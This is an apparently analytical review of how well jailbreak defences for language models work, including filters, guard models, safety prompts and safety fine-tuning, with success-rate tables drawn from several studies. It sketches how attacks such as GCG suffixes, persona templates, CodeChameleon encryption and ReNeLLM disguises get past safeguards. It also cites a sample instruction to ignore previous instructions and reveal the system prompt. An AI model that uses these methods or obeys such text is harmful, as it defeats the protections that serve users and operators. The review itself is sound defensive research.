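The robustly aligned model uses the chat model itself to check prompts. It makes many copies of each prompt, drops some tokens at random from each copy, and blocks the prompt if the chat model refuses enough of them. If each copy loses 30% of its tokens, a 20-token suffix stays intact in fewer than one copy in a thousand (0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008). A story or an argument, however, will usually still make sense.

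This method depends on the model refusing the request once the attack no longer works, and Vicuna often doesn't. In Luo and Han's test, Vicuna gave a harmful answer to the plain request in about 32% of single tries.

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 attacks on nine models and tests the attacks against eight defences, including erase-and-check. An earlier version, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024), covers eight models, among them Vicuna-7B, three Llama models and GPT-4. Chu and colleagues wrote or collected 160 questions, ten for each of 16 kinds of misuse that AI companies' policies forbid. Most attacks that revise their prompts could make up to 50 revisions per question, while GCG and a similar search had 500 steps. The target model gave one answer to each finished prompt.

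GPT-4 judged each answer on three criteria: whether it added anything to the question, gave what the question asked for, and was relevant. Its verdicts matched human labels on about 95% of 640 answers. The models answered 41% of the plain questions on average, partly because the list includes topics they rarely refuse, such as political campaigning.

Zhang and colleagues reported that erase-and-check works only against unreadable text, but Chu and colleagues found that it also reduced the success of readable attacks. Averaged over the eight models, it cut success rates from 61% to 33% for PAIR, from 55% to 30% for GPTFuzzer, and from 52% to 0% for MasterKey, which has a language model rewrite a handwritten jailbreak. Chu and colleagues used Llama 2 for the safety check, and a cautious model may recognise a readable attack as harmful without any erasing. If so, much of the benefit comes from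 the checker, and a difference in checkers could explain why the two groups' findings disagree.

Translation into Zulu had a 28% success rate with or without erase-and-check, but the perplexity filter cut it to 4%. Chu and colleagues scored perplexity with GPT-2, an old model trained mainly on English, and set the threshold just above the highest score among their plain questions. Ordinary Zulu is as improbable under GPT-2 as an optimised suffix, so the filter would probably block harmless Zulu prompts too.

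### Trained guard models

Guard models are models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, but they differ in what they count as unsafe. Meta's Prompt Guard detects the style of an attack. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* page, version 2 labels a prompt malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful. WildGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard detect harmful content instead, so a plain request for help with a crime should trigger them but not Prompt Guard.

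Luo and Han tested the perplexity filter, the 86-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2, WildGuard (7 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion) against five attacks. The table shows attack success rates on Vicuna-7B for 100 JailbreakBench requests, as judged by HarmBench's classifier. The last row shows the average relative drop in success rate over the five attacks on both Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

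| Attack (attempt budget) | No filter | Perplexity | Prompt Guard 2 | gpt-oss-safeguard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive (15) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| DSN (15) | 93% | 1% | 60% | 18% | 3% |
| Refusal suppression (5) | 94% | 94% | 0% | 17% | 2% |
| SequentialBreak (36) | 100% | 100% | 57% | 26% | 23% |
| ReNeLLM (80) | 91% | 94% | 94% | 62% | 60% |
| Average relative drop | | 19.2% | 54.0% | 70.1% | 79.9% |

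The filters are more selective than their averages suggest. The perplexity filter's 19.2% comes entirely from DSN. Prompt Guard 2 stopped every attempt by Adaptive and refusal suppression, whose templates give the model explicit rules about how to answer. These two attacks account for 40 of the 54 percentage points in its average. It stopped no attempts by ReNeLLM, which presents the request as a piece of code or text to complete, so its average would be far lower if the test included more attacks like ReNeLLM.

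WildGuard did best overall, and its results varied less from attack to attack than Prompt Guard 2's. On Vicuna it did better than gpt-oss-safeguard against all five attacks, though it is about a third of the size. On GPT-3.5 it did worse against ReNeLLM, which succeeded on 72% of requests with WildGuard and 64% with gpt-oss-safeguard. The two filters may differ partly in what they classify as harmful. With gpt-oss-safeguard, Adaptive, DSN and refusal suppression succeeded on 18%, 18% and 17% of requests, although they work in very different ways. A possible explanation is that the filter classified the same 17 or so requests as acceptable, however the attacker phrased them. This fits Luo and Han's suggestion that some JailbreakBench requests may no longer break safety policies.

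ReNeLLM and SequentialBreak were the hardest attacks for both content filters to stop. These two attacks disguise the request, and they were also allowed the most tries. In single runs of 20 tries, WildGuard cut ReNeLLM's average success rate from about 60% to 25%, a much larger relative drop than over all 80 tries.

### Why results for Prompt Guard conflict

In Zhang and colleagues' grid, Prompt Guard reduced the success rate of all 13 attacks to 0%, but Chu and colleagues found that several of the same attacks passed almost unhindered. Their figures below are averages over eight models, or over the five open ones for COLD and AdvPrompter. DrAttack splits a request into harmless-looking fragments, and COLD is a gradient search that aims for fluent text.

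| Attack | Starts from a handwritten jailbreak? | No defence | With Prompt Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | Yes | 55% | 1% |
| MasterKey | Yes | 52% | 0% |
| Developer mode | Yes | 41% | 0% |
| TAP | No | 64% | 59% |
| DrAttack | No | 62% | 55% |
| PAIR | No | 61% | 53% |
| COLD | No | 45% | 39% |
| AdvPrompter | No | 34% | 29% |

Chu and colleagues conclude that Prompt Guard catches attacks built from well-known jailbreak prompts, which resemble one another, but misses attacks that generate each prompt from scratch. Even with all eight defences running together, DrAttack succeeded on 34% of questions, TAP on 19%, and PAIR and COLD on 17% each.

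A difference in version cannot explain the conflict. Chu and colleagues used version 1, and Zhang and colleagues must have used it too, because they published in February 2025 and Meta didn't release version 2 until that April.

The most likely explanation is that different labels were counted as a block. Version 1 classifies text as benign, jailbreak or injection. In the examples on Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* page, the jailbreak tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and reveal its system prompt, while the injection only asks it to recommend one product over all others. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page explains that prompt injection exploits untrusted text in the model's context, such as material from third parties. An instruction is suspicious in a web page that the model has been asked to summarise, but a user's prompt is normally an instruction.

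In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) added version 1's jailbreak and injection scores together and set the blocking threshold at 0.99. They collected 417 harmful requests from five existing lists, after removing near-duplicates, and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. On Vicuna-7B, the filter flagged at least 99% of the prompts from eight of nine attacks, including PAIR and TAP, but it also flagged all the harmless requests.

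The exception was DeepInception, at 54%, which looks like a mistake in the results table. DeepInception is a fixed template, so a filter should flag about the same share of its prompts whichever model is the target. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Prompt Guard flagged 100% and another filter, InjecGuard, flagged 54%. For Vicuna, the two figures are reversed, so someone probably swapped them.

A stricter threshold does not explain the extra blocking either, since 0.99 is already close to the maximum score. Differences between the attack prompts aren't needed to explain it, because a filter that flags ordinary harmless questions will flag almost any version of PAIR. Chu and colleagues' results look like those of a filter that counts only the jailbreak label, although a different threshold for that label could also have changed their numbers.

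Zhang and colleagues' 0% results are consistent with a filter that counts both labels. Their attacks included translation, which should not look like an attempt to override instructions, and in Chu and colleagues' test Prompt Guard lowered the Zulu attack's success rate only from 28% to 27%. If Zhang and colleagues' filter did count both labels, it would also have refused nearly all harmless requests. Their results are therefore poor evidence that Prompt Guard can protect a usable chat service.

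Version 2 has no injection label, which removes the ambiguity. Luo and Han found that it barely affected ordinary answers. Much as in Chu and colleagues' results, it worked very well against handwritten templates but was useless against ReNeLLM. Their 54% average describes this filter better than Zhang and colleagues' 0%, but that average depends heavily on the choice of attacks.

### How well content filters see through disguises

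Xin and colleagues also tested filters that look for harmful content. The table gives each attack's success rate on Vicuna-7B without a filter, as judged by GPT-4, followed by the share of the attack's 417 prompts that each filter flagged. OpenAI's moderation service is a classifier for unwanted content. GradSafe computes the gradients that a model would produce if it agreed to the prompt, and compares them with the pattern typical of unsafe prompts. For the third filter, Xin and colleagues asked o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, whether the text was harmful.

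| Attack | Success, no filter | Llama Guard flags | OpenAI moderation flags | GradSafe flags | o3 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 98% | 100% | 100% | 59% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 76% | 50% | 78% | 99% |
| TAP | 88% | 84% | 64% | 86% | 98% |
| ReNeLLM | 85% | 86% | 41% | 1% | 97% |
| PAIR | 73% | 82% | 61% | 79% | 92% |
| DrAttack | 64% | 59% | 49% | 17% | 97% |
| DeepInception | 62% | 87% | 73% | 15% | 99% |
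| AdvPrompter | 49% | 93% | 73% | 94% | 98% |
| CodeChameleon | 12% | 35% | 2% | 0% | 97% |

Adaptive was the most successful attack on the unfiltered model, but three of the four filters flagged all of its prompts. Xin and colleagues conclude that tests on unfiltered models have probably overstated the danger of many attacks, since at least one filter detects nearly all of them. However, none of these attackers was trying to get past a filter.

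How much a filter lowers the attack success rate depends on which prompts it flags, not just how many. Llama Guard flagged 59% of DrAttack's prompts, and 64% of all DrAttack's prompts worked with no filter. The success rate with the filter could be anywhere from 5%, if every flagged prompt would have succeeded, to 41%, if the filter caught every prompt that would have failed anyway. Chu and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by reporting both the share of prompts that pass each filter and the success rate that remains.

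Of the four filters in the table, o3 flagged the largest share of prompts for every attack, tying with two others on Adaptive. In Luo and Han's test, no filter did best against every attack. On Vicuna, the perplexity filter did best against DSN, and WildGuard did best against SequentialBreak and ReNeLLM. Wang and colleagues also found no single best defence in a 2026 review of jailbreak guardrails. According to Luo and Han, the review tested nine guardrails against nine attacks and weighed security against speed and usefulness.

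Testing on Vicuna can also make a filter's misses look harmless. CodeChameleon encrypts the request and supplies a program for decoding it. Llama Guard flagged only 35% of these prompts and OpenAI's moderation service 2%, but this mattered little on Vicuna, where the attack worked on only 12% of requests. The model may be too weak to follow the decoding instructions most of the time.

Xin and colleagues found that the same attack succeeded on 71% of requests to GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, when there was no filter. Llama Guard flagged 39% of these prompts, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 10%, and the reasoning model o3 flagged 97%. Even if every flagged prompt would otherwise have worked, the attack would still have succeeded on at least 32% of requests with Llama Guard as the only input filter, and at least 61% with the moderation service. A filter that looks for harmful content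 has to interpret disguised requests about as well as the model it protects, so a small filter that works for Vicuna may not work for a more capable model.

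## How much do prompt-level guards stop?

A prompt-level guard changes the text that the chat model reads but passes every prompt on, so the model must still refuse harmful requests itself. An input filter instead blocks a prompt or passes it on unchanged. Some prompt-level guards add text, such as a safety instruction or examples of refusals. Others rewrite the prompt in a way that may break the attack.

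### Guards that add text

The self-reminder is a short instruction to answer responsibly. It works only if the model gives it more weight than the attacker's instructions. Some testers wrap it around the user's message, some put it in the system prompt, and some add it after the message so that the model reads it last, so results reported for "the self-reminder" are not all for the same prompt.

Goal prioritisation also instructs the model to put safety before helpfulness when the two conflict. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, argue that a plain safety reminder does not make this priority clear to the model. Their guard states the priority and gives one example of a harmless question with a helpful answer and one of a harmful question with a refusal. Before replying, the model must write a short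 analysis of whether answering would break the rule. The operator can hide this analysis from the user.

A test of the separate parts on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) combined 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 harmful questions and used a trained classifier as judge. The full guard cut the success rate over the 1,000 combinations from 66.4% to 3.6%. The rate was 10.8% without the examples and 10.5% without the analysis. The instruction therefore accounts for most of the reduction, but each of the other parts stops about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

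The in-context defence consists of examples alone. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, put one or two harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, before the user's message. It is the reverse of the in-context attack, which they introduced in the same paper. To explain why so few examples might be enough, they treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

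P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S

where P_H produces harmful answers, P_S produces safe ones, and λ is the weight of the harmful source. They assume that a refusal is at least e^Δ times as likely to come from the safe source as from the harmful one. Each refusal in the prompt then shifts the weight towards the safe source, and after k refusals the odds in favour of the harmful source are at most

λ / (1 − λ) × e^(−kΔ)

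If λ is 0.3 and Δ is 2, two refusals reduce the odds from about 0.43 to 0.008.

Examples of compliance in the prompt make harmful answers more likely. Wei, Wang and colleagues tested this on Vicuna-7B with AdvBench requests. They judged the answers with a list of refusal phrases and HarmBench's classifier, and people settled any disagreements. An in-context attack with one harmful example succeeded on 8% of requests without the guard and on 1% with a guard of two example refusals. With ten harmful examples, it succeeded on 87% without the guard and 56% with it. The formula covers only plain requests and examples, so it does not show how many refusals would outweigh a role-play or a persuasive story.

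Spotlighting puts markers around the user's message, and the system prompt tells the model to treat everything between them as data, not instructions. The method comes from work on prompt injection, where only third-party material contains the attack. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) point out in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* that in a jailbreak the whole message is the attack. A model that applied the rule strictly would also ignore ordinary requests, so spotlighting depends on the model applying it selectively.

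Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) adapts GCG's gradient-based search for defence. It looks for a suffix that makes safe answers likely under a range of attacks, and the operator adds this suffix to every prompt. Defensive Prompt Patch (DPP) also adds an optimised suffix. Both depend on the suffix working against attacks, and often on models, that the search did not use.

### Guards that rewrite the prompt

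Paraphrasing uses a second language model to reword the user's message before it reaches the target model. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, gets an answer to each copy, and chooses the final answer by majority vote.

Both methods exploit the fact that an optimised suffix depends on its exact tokens. But the model still has to refuse the underlying request, and in Luo and Han's test Vicuna answered harmful requests with no attack added about a third of the time. On a model like that, the success rate could stay high even if a guard removed every attack.

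Majority voting can also help the attacker if the attack usually works on altered copies of the prompt. Suppose each of ten copies independently has a 70% chance of drawing a harmful answer. More than half of them will then do so about 85% of the time. If the chance is 30%, a harmful majority occurs only about 5% of the time, so the vote suppresses the attack.

### Five guards against thirteen attacks

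Zhang and colleagues included five prompt-level guards in their tests of Vicuna-7B-v1.5. Their table gives attack success rates on 50 HarmBench requests, as judged by Llama-Guard-3-8B, but doesn't give the number of attempts allowed.

| Attack | No guard | Goal prioritisation | Self-reminder | In-context examples | Paraphrasing | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 92% | 74% | 84% | 90% | 46% | 74% |
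| GPTFuzzer | 88% | 0% | 0% | 86% | 14% | 4% |
| GCG | 82% | 0% | 12% | 24% | 34% | 26% |
| SAA | 80% | 0% | 10% | 14% | 46% | 24% |
| TAP | 76% | 10% | 36% | 24% | 56% | 70% |
| ReNeLLM | 72% | 0% | 12% | 14% | 30% | 30% |
| DeepInception | 70% | 0% | 4% | 2% | 78% | 74% |
| PAIR | 64% | 14% | 18% | 26% | 66% | 82% |
| Jailbroken | 46% | 18% | 48% | 72% | 18% | 62% |
| MultiLingual | 36% | 2% | 14% | 14% | 30% | 44% |
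| Cipher | 33.8% | 10.6% | 15.1% | 2.3% | 27.1% | 13.3% |
| AdvPrompter | 32% | 0% | 4% | 6% | 38% | 40% |
| In-context attack | 24% | 4% | 20% | 4% | 10% | 22% |
| Average | 61.2% | 10.2% | 21.3% | 29.1% | 37.9% | 43.5% |

Every attack except AutoDAN and Cipher had its lowest or joint-lowest success rate under goal prioritisation. The three guards that add text did better on average than the two that rewrite the prompt. The difference is largest for DeepInception. Rewording left its nested stories almost intact, but they rarely worked once the prompt contained a safety instruction or refusals.

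All five guards cut GCG's success rate by more than half, but the two rewriting guards still left it at 34% and 26%. Vicuna answers plain harmful requests about as often, so these guards may have disabled most of the suffixes without making the model refuse.

The self-reminder stopped most of GCG's attacks but cut AutoDAN's success rate only from 92% to 84%. AutoDAN evolves its prompts from a handwritten jailbreak, so they contain a long set of instructions that compete with the reminder. Paraphrasing worked best against AutoDAN, perhaps because it drops some of those instructions. Zhang, Yang and colleagues had found a similar difference on an earlier version of Vicuna-7B, where the self-reminder cut the success rate of optimised suffixes from 37.5% to 2.5% but left that of role-plays with several characters at about 87%.

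In 10 of the 65 combinations of attack and guard, the attack did better with the guard than without it. Most of these increases are only a few requests and could be chance. The largest came when in-context examples were used to guard against Jailbroken, whose successes rose from 23 to 36 of 50 requests. Zhang and colleagues do not explain this increase. Five of the ten increases occurred with SmoothLLM, including PAIR's rise from 64% to 82%. Majority voting could produce this pattern, since PAIR's readable prompts should often still work after a few characters are changed.

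### Goal prioritisation on stronger and weaker models

Goal prioritisation protected Vicuna-7B much less in its designers' test. The table gives attack success rates over the same 1,000 pairs of jailbreak prompts and questions, again using the trained classifier to judge success.

| Model | No guard | Self-reminder | Goal prioritisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 57.8% | 43.7% | 35.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 64.5% | 51.6% | 20.8% |
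| Vicuna-33B | 68.2% | 56.3% | 19.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.2% | 10.3% | 3.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 21.0% | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 66.4% | 28.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% |

Zhang, Yang and colleagues conclude that stronger models are easier to defend because they are better at following the guard's instructions as well as the attacker's. Results from the three sizes of Vicuna support this. The smallest Vicuna also lost the most usefulness. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on 80 harmless questions fell from 72.5% to 50%, while GPT-4's fell from 96.3% to 92.5%. But size cannot explain why the guard cut the attack success rate by 84% on Llama-2-7B and by only 39% on Vicuna-7B. Llama 2 had much more safety training, which probably made it more likely to follow the guard's instructions.

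Calculated the same way, the relative drop for Vicuna-7B in the later grid is 83%, and the choice of attacks may explain much of the difference. In the 2023 test, 21 of the 50 jailbreak prompts were role-plays or invented an unrestricted mode, and these still succeeded 59% to 76% of the time with the guard in place. The grid contains few such attacks. AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer both start from handwritten jailbreaks, so AutoDAN's 74% fits this explanation but GPTFuzzer's 0% does not. The Vicuna version and the judge also changed between the two tests.

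The exact wording of the guard mattered less. Across seven variants with different examples or a reworded instruction, attacks on Vicuna-13B succeeded 22.5% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points. Even a poor variant would usually let through fewer attacks than the self-reminder, which let through 51.6%.

### Plain requests to two newer models

Bayoumi and colleagues tested eight prompt-level guards on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, as a first step towards a layered defence that also checks the model's answer. For the static test, they ran each of 300 HarmBench requests once per guard and judged the responses with HarmBench's classifier. The requests appear to have contained no jailbreak, so the test mainly measures whether a guard makes the model refuse requests it would otherwise answer.

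| Guard | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 21.7% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 7.0% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Escape-deletion | 34.0% | 12.3% |
| Paraphrasing | 31.3% | 13.7% |
| Ignore-shield | 24.0% | 14.3% |
| Fake completion, as a model turn | 38.0% | 15.0% |
| Fake completion | 36.7% | 16.3% |

Ignore-shield, escape-deletion and the two versions of fake completion use techniques from prompt injection. Ignore-shield tells the model to disregard any instructions in the message. Escape-deletion adds characters that imitate deleting the message, then repeats the request. Fake completion inserts a reply that says the task is finished, and also repeats the request.

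Spotlighting and the self-reminder did best on both models. They differ by nine requests on Qwen and three on Llama, too few to rank them, although the self-reminder is clearly ahead on Llama when the attacker gets ten attempts. Both guards helped much more on Llama, where they cut the attack success rate by 63% and 68%, than on Qwen, where they cut it by 31% and 40%. Bayoumi and colleagues write that both guards roughly halve the success rate, which is an average across the two models.

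They also conclude that escape-deletion and fake completion do nothing. This is true on Qwen, but on Llama escape-deletion cut the number of successful requests from 65 to 37, too large a drop to attribute to chance. These guards contain no safety instruction, so Llama may become more cautious when a prompt looks odd. If so, some of the self-reminder's effect on Llama may come from the presence of extra text rather than its content. Similarly, paraphrasing helped on Llama, while the small change on Qwen is within chance.

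### System prompts and chat templates

A model tested as "undefended" may already have a prompt-level guard in its default system prompt. Llama 2's original system prompt included instructions to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content, while Vicuna's included only a description of the assistant's answers as helpful, detailed and polite. Some testers kept these defaults and others removed them. Luo and Han left out Llama 2's prompt because Meta had since dropped it.

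Xu, Liu and Liu (2024) measured the effect of such a prompt in *Bag of Tricks*. They combined Llama 2's system prompt with a self-reminder and tested it on five models with 50 AdvBench requests. They judged the responses in two ways, with a list of refusal phrases and with GPT-4, but their chart does not show which method produced these figures.

| Model | AutoDAN, no safety prompt | AutoDAN, safety prompt | PAIR, no safety prompt | PAIR, safety prompt |
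|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 28% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 90% | 64% | 68% | 32% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 88% | 60% | 42% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 82% | 88% | 60% |

The safety prompt stopped both attacks completely on the two Llama models, but it stopped fewer than half of AutoDAN's successful attacks on the other three. An attack tested on Llama 2 with its default system prompt could therefore look useless because of the prompt rather than the model's weights.

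Chat templates have a similar hidden effect. A template is the fixed text that separates the user's message from the model's answer, and each model is meant to be used with the one from its training. Xu, Liu and Liu emptied the system prompts and replaced each model's template with a generic one. On Llama-3-8B, AutoDAN's success rate rose from 14% to 68% and PAIR's from 8% to 26%. But AutoDAN's rate fell from 90% to 80% on Vicuna-7B and from 86% to 74% on Mistral-7B, so the results only partly support their conclusion that the default template makes models more robust. Safety training may be tied to the template in only some models.

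They also tested the self-reminder, RPO and SmoothLLM against seven attacks, again on 50 AdvBench requests. With GPT-4 as judge, the attacks' average success rate on Vicuna-13B fell from 46.9% to 32.9% with the self-reminder, 27.1% with RPO and 9.1% with SmoothLLM. SmoothLLM, the most effective of these three guards, was the least effective of the five in Zhang and colleagues' grid.

Poor answers may be part of the reason. When Xu, Liu and Liu counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, SmoothLLM appeared to raise the average success rate from 76.3% to 91.7%. Many of these answers must have been neither refusals nor harmful by GPT-4's rating. One answer they print, to an AdvPrompter prompt, is an irrelevant sentence about checking answers, in capital letters without spaces. With RPO, the model answered the same prompt by repeating one number. AdvPrompter's 0% success rate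 against RPO on Vicuna-13B may therefore be partly due to RPO stopping the model from answering sensibly.

In one case, though, RPO raised the attack success rate, from 32% to 54% for AutoDAN on Llama-2-7B, again with GPT-4 as judge.

### Why results for the self-reminder differ

The self-reminder cut the average attack success rate by 65% in Zhang and colleagues' grid, but Luo and Han report an average relative drop of only 18.1%. The averaging method does not explain the gap. Luo and Han calculated the drop for each attack and then averaged the results, and doing the same with the grid still gives about 62%.

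Luo and Han's attacks had between 5 and 80 tries per request, which explains part of the gap. They also report results for a single run, in which an attack uses each of its variants once. That takes one answer each for Adaptive and refusal suppression, three for SequentialBreak, five for DSN and 20 for ReNeLLM. The table compares the average relative drop in single runs with the drop at the full budget, over five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Luo and Han used 100 JailbreakBench requests, with HarmBench's classifier as judge.

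| Guard | Single run | Full attempt budget |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reminder | 29% | 18.1% |
| In-context examples | 19% | 12.1% |
| RPO | 8% | 2.2% |
| DPP | 2% | 2.1% |
| In-context examples, then self-reminder | 47% | 30.5% |

SequentialBreak's results on Vicuna show how repeated tries hide a guard's effect. The self-reminder cut the attack's success rate from 52% to 31% in a single run, but only from 100% to 96% over 12 runs. If every request had a 31% chance of success in each run, about 99% would succeed at least once in 12 runs.

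A comparison on Vicuna alone makes the self-reminder look even weaker, because the average relative drop over the full budget was only 10% on Vicuna, compared with 26% on GPT-3.5. Placing the self-reminder after ten refusal examples also helped far more on GPT-3.5, where Adaptive fell from 93% to 3% in single runs, than on Vicuna, where it fell from 83% to 51%. Putting the self-reminder before the examples reduced the average relative drop over both models from 30.5% to 21.9%, so the position of the text matters too.

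The choice of attacks also matters. Luo and Han picked five that had worked well on undefended models, while the grid includes DeepInception and GPTFuzzer, which the self-reminder stopped almost completely. But neither this nor the number of tries can explain the results for Adaptive, an attack both studies tested. With one answer per request, Luo and Han found that the self-reminder cut Adaptive's success rate on Vicuna from 83% to 78%. Zhang and colleagues, who call the same kind of attack SAA, found a drop from 80% to 10%. The two studies used different suffixes, requests and judges, and perhaps placed the reminder differently.

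Other tests on Vicuna are closer to Luo and Han's results. The table gives the relative drop in each study's average success rate. Wei, Wang and colleagues used AdvBench requests and GCG suffixes found by searches on other models.

| Study | Model | Attacks | No guard | Self-reminder | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 13 attacks | 61.2% | 21.3% | 65% |
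| Wei, Wang and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | Prepared GCG suffixes | 60% | 39% | 35% |
| Xu, Liu and Liu | Vicuna-13B | 7 attacks | 46.9% | 32.9% | 30% |
| Luo and Han | Vicuna-7B | 5 attacks, single run | 69.6% | 51.9% | 25% |
| Zhang, Yang and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 50 jailbreak prompts | 57.8% | 43.7% | 24% |
| Wei, Wang and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | PAIR, 20 steps | 59% | 50% | 15% |
| Luo and Han | Vicuna-7B | 5 attacks, full budget | 95.6% | 85.8% | 10% |
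| Bayoumi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Plain requests | 34.0% | 23.3% | 31% |
| Xu, Liu and Liu | Llama-2-7B | 7 attacks | 20.6% | 3.4% | 83% |
| Bayoumi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Plain requests | 21.7% | 8.0% | 63% |
| Zhang, Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 50 jailbreak prompts | 22.2% | 10.3% | 54% |

On Vicuna, every result except the grid's lies between 10% and 35%, so the self-reminder probably stops about a quarter to a third of the attacks that would otherwise succeed when the attacker has few tries, and fewer when the attacker has many. On the Llama models it stopped more than half. A reminder can prompt a model to refuse only if training has already taught it what to refuse, and Vicuna had much less of that training than the Llama models.

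## How much does safety fine-tuning stop?

Safety fine-tuning changes the model's weights so that the model refuses harmful requests or cannot easily answer them. The protection stays in place whatever the system prompt contains, and it adds almost no computation to each answer. Published results range from almost no effect to nearly complete protection, depending on what the training changes, how much training the model gets, and which attacks the tester tries.

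### Refusals, rewards and unlearning

Safety tuning, the simplest method, trains the model on examples of refusals. Each example pairs a harmful request x with a refusal y, and training adjusts the weights to minimise

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the refusal's t-th token. This is the usual loss for teaching a model to imitate text. It makes a harmful answer less likely only by making a refusal more likely in its place. An attack that gets the model past the first words of the refusal may find the ability to write the harmful answer intact.

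Safe RLHF uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model writes its own answers and training favours those that score well. People compare pairs of answers, once for helpfulness and once for harm, and their choices train two scoring models. The chat model's training then aims to

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

where R is the helpfulness score, C is the harm score, E is the average over requests and answers, and d is the limit on harm. In practice, the training subtracts a multiple of C from R and increases that multiple whenever the average harm exceeds the limit.

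Safe Unlearning trains the model to give lower probability to sample harmful answers and higher probability to refusals of the same requests, while keeping its behaviour on harmless requests close to what it was. Its loss is a weighted sum of three terms, one for each of these aims.

### Three trained versions of Vicuna

Zhang and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B-v1.5 with each method on about 1,000 examples. The table gives attack success rates on 50 HarmBench requests, judged by Llama-Guard-3-8B. It does not list how many attempts each attack was allowed.

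| Attack | Original | Safety tuning | Safe RLHF | Safe Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 92% | 88% | 85% | 18% |
| GPTFuzzer | 88% | 94% | 84% | 4% |
| GCG | 82% | 78% | 14% | 10% |
| SAA | 80% | 76% | 18% | 10% |
| TAP | 76% | 56% | 62% | 8% |
| ReNeLLM | 72% | 66% | 56% | 10% |
| DeepInception | 70% | 74% | 48% | 40% |
| PAIR | 64% | 76% | 66% | 20% |
| Jailbroken | 46% | 10% | 44% | 42% |
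| MultiLingual | 36% | 28% | 32% | 10% |
| Cipher | 33.8% | 34.2% | 17.0% | 14.7% |
| AdvPrompter | 32% | 36% | 34% | 4% |
| In-context attack | 24% | 22% | 20% | 2% |
| Average | 61.2% | 56.8% | 44.6% | 14.8% |

Safety tuning hardly helped. Most of the small drop in average attack success came from Jailbroken, and without that attack the average falls by less than two points. Safe RLHF lowered the average by 16.6 points, 10 of which came from GCG and SAA, the two attacks with searched suffixes that had done best on the original model. It made almost no difference to PAIR or GPTFuzzer. If the suffixes were found by searching on the original weights, any change to the weights might have broken some of them, but safety tuning also changed the weights and GCG still succeeded 78% of the time.

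Safe Unlearning cut the average by about three-quarters and did best of the three against every attack except Jailbroken. Its two worst results are doubtful. DeepInception's 40% includes many harmless stories. On Jailbroken, safety tuning has 10% and unlearning 42%, which reverses the usual order, so someone may have swapped the two figures. But Jailbroken also stayed above 40% under several unrelated defences, including the perplexity filter and the self-reminder, so the 42% could be real. ReNeLLM's 10% is another of the suspect figures that match GCG's exactly.

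This may not be a fair test, even though the training sets are the same size. An unlearning example contains a harmful answer for the model to suppress, while a safety-tuning example contains only a refusal. Reinforcement learning may need more data than either, since its scoring models must first learn to recognise harm, and the chat model must then produce harmful answers before training can penalise them. The researchers may also have known the best settings for Safe Unlearning, which came from their own group. Goal prioritisation, the best of the five prompt-level guards in the same grid, came from that group too. The results show what each method can do for a weakly protected model with little training data, but leave open which would do best with ten or a hundred times as much.

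### The same base model with more safety training

Llama-2-7B-Chat gives some idea of what safety training can do on a larger scale. It was built from the same base model as Vicuna-7B-v1.5, but Meta gave it extensive safety training, including refusal examples and reinforcement learning with a separate reward for safety. The rest of their chat training also differs, so safety training may not explain every difference between the two models.

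Luo and Han tested both models, and the later Llama-3.1-8B, without a safety system prompt. The table gives success rates on 100 JailbreakBench requests, as judged by HarmBench's classifier.

| Attack (attempt budget) | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request (36) | 94% | 9% | 26% |
| AIM persona (5) | 100% | 5% | 33% |
| Developer mode persona (5) | 99% | 9% | 59% |
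| Prefix injection (5) | 99% | 7% | 10% |
| Refusal suppression (5) | 94% | 19% | 46% |
| Adaptive (15) | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| GCG suffixes (15) | 100% | 42% | 40% |
| DSN suffixes (15) | 93% | 97% | 30% |
| TAP (80) | 75% | 34% | 33% |
| PAP (80) | 70% | 42% | 94% |
| FlipAttack (36) | 98% | 58% | 81% |
| Translation (36) | 100% | 71% | 88% |
| ReNeLLM (80) | 91% | 81% | 91% |
| SequentialBreak (36) | 100% | 97% | 100% |
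| CodeAttack (36) | 99% | 100% | 100% |

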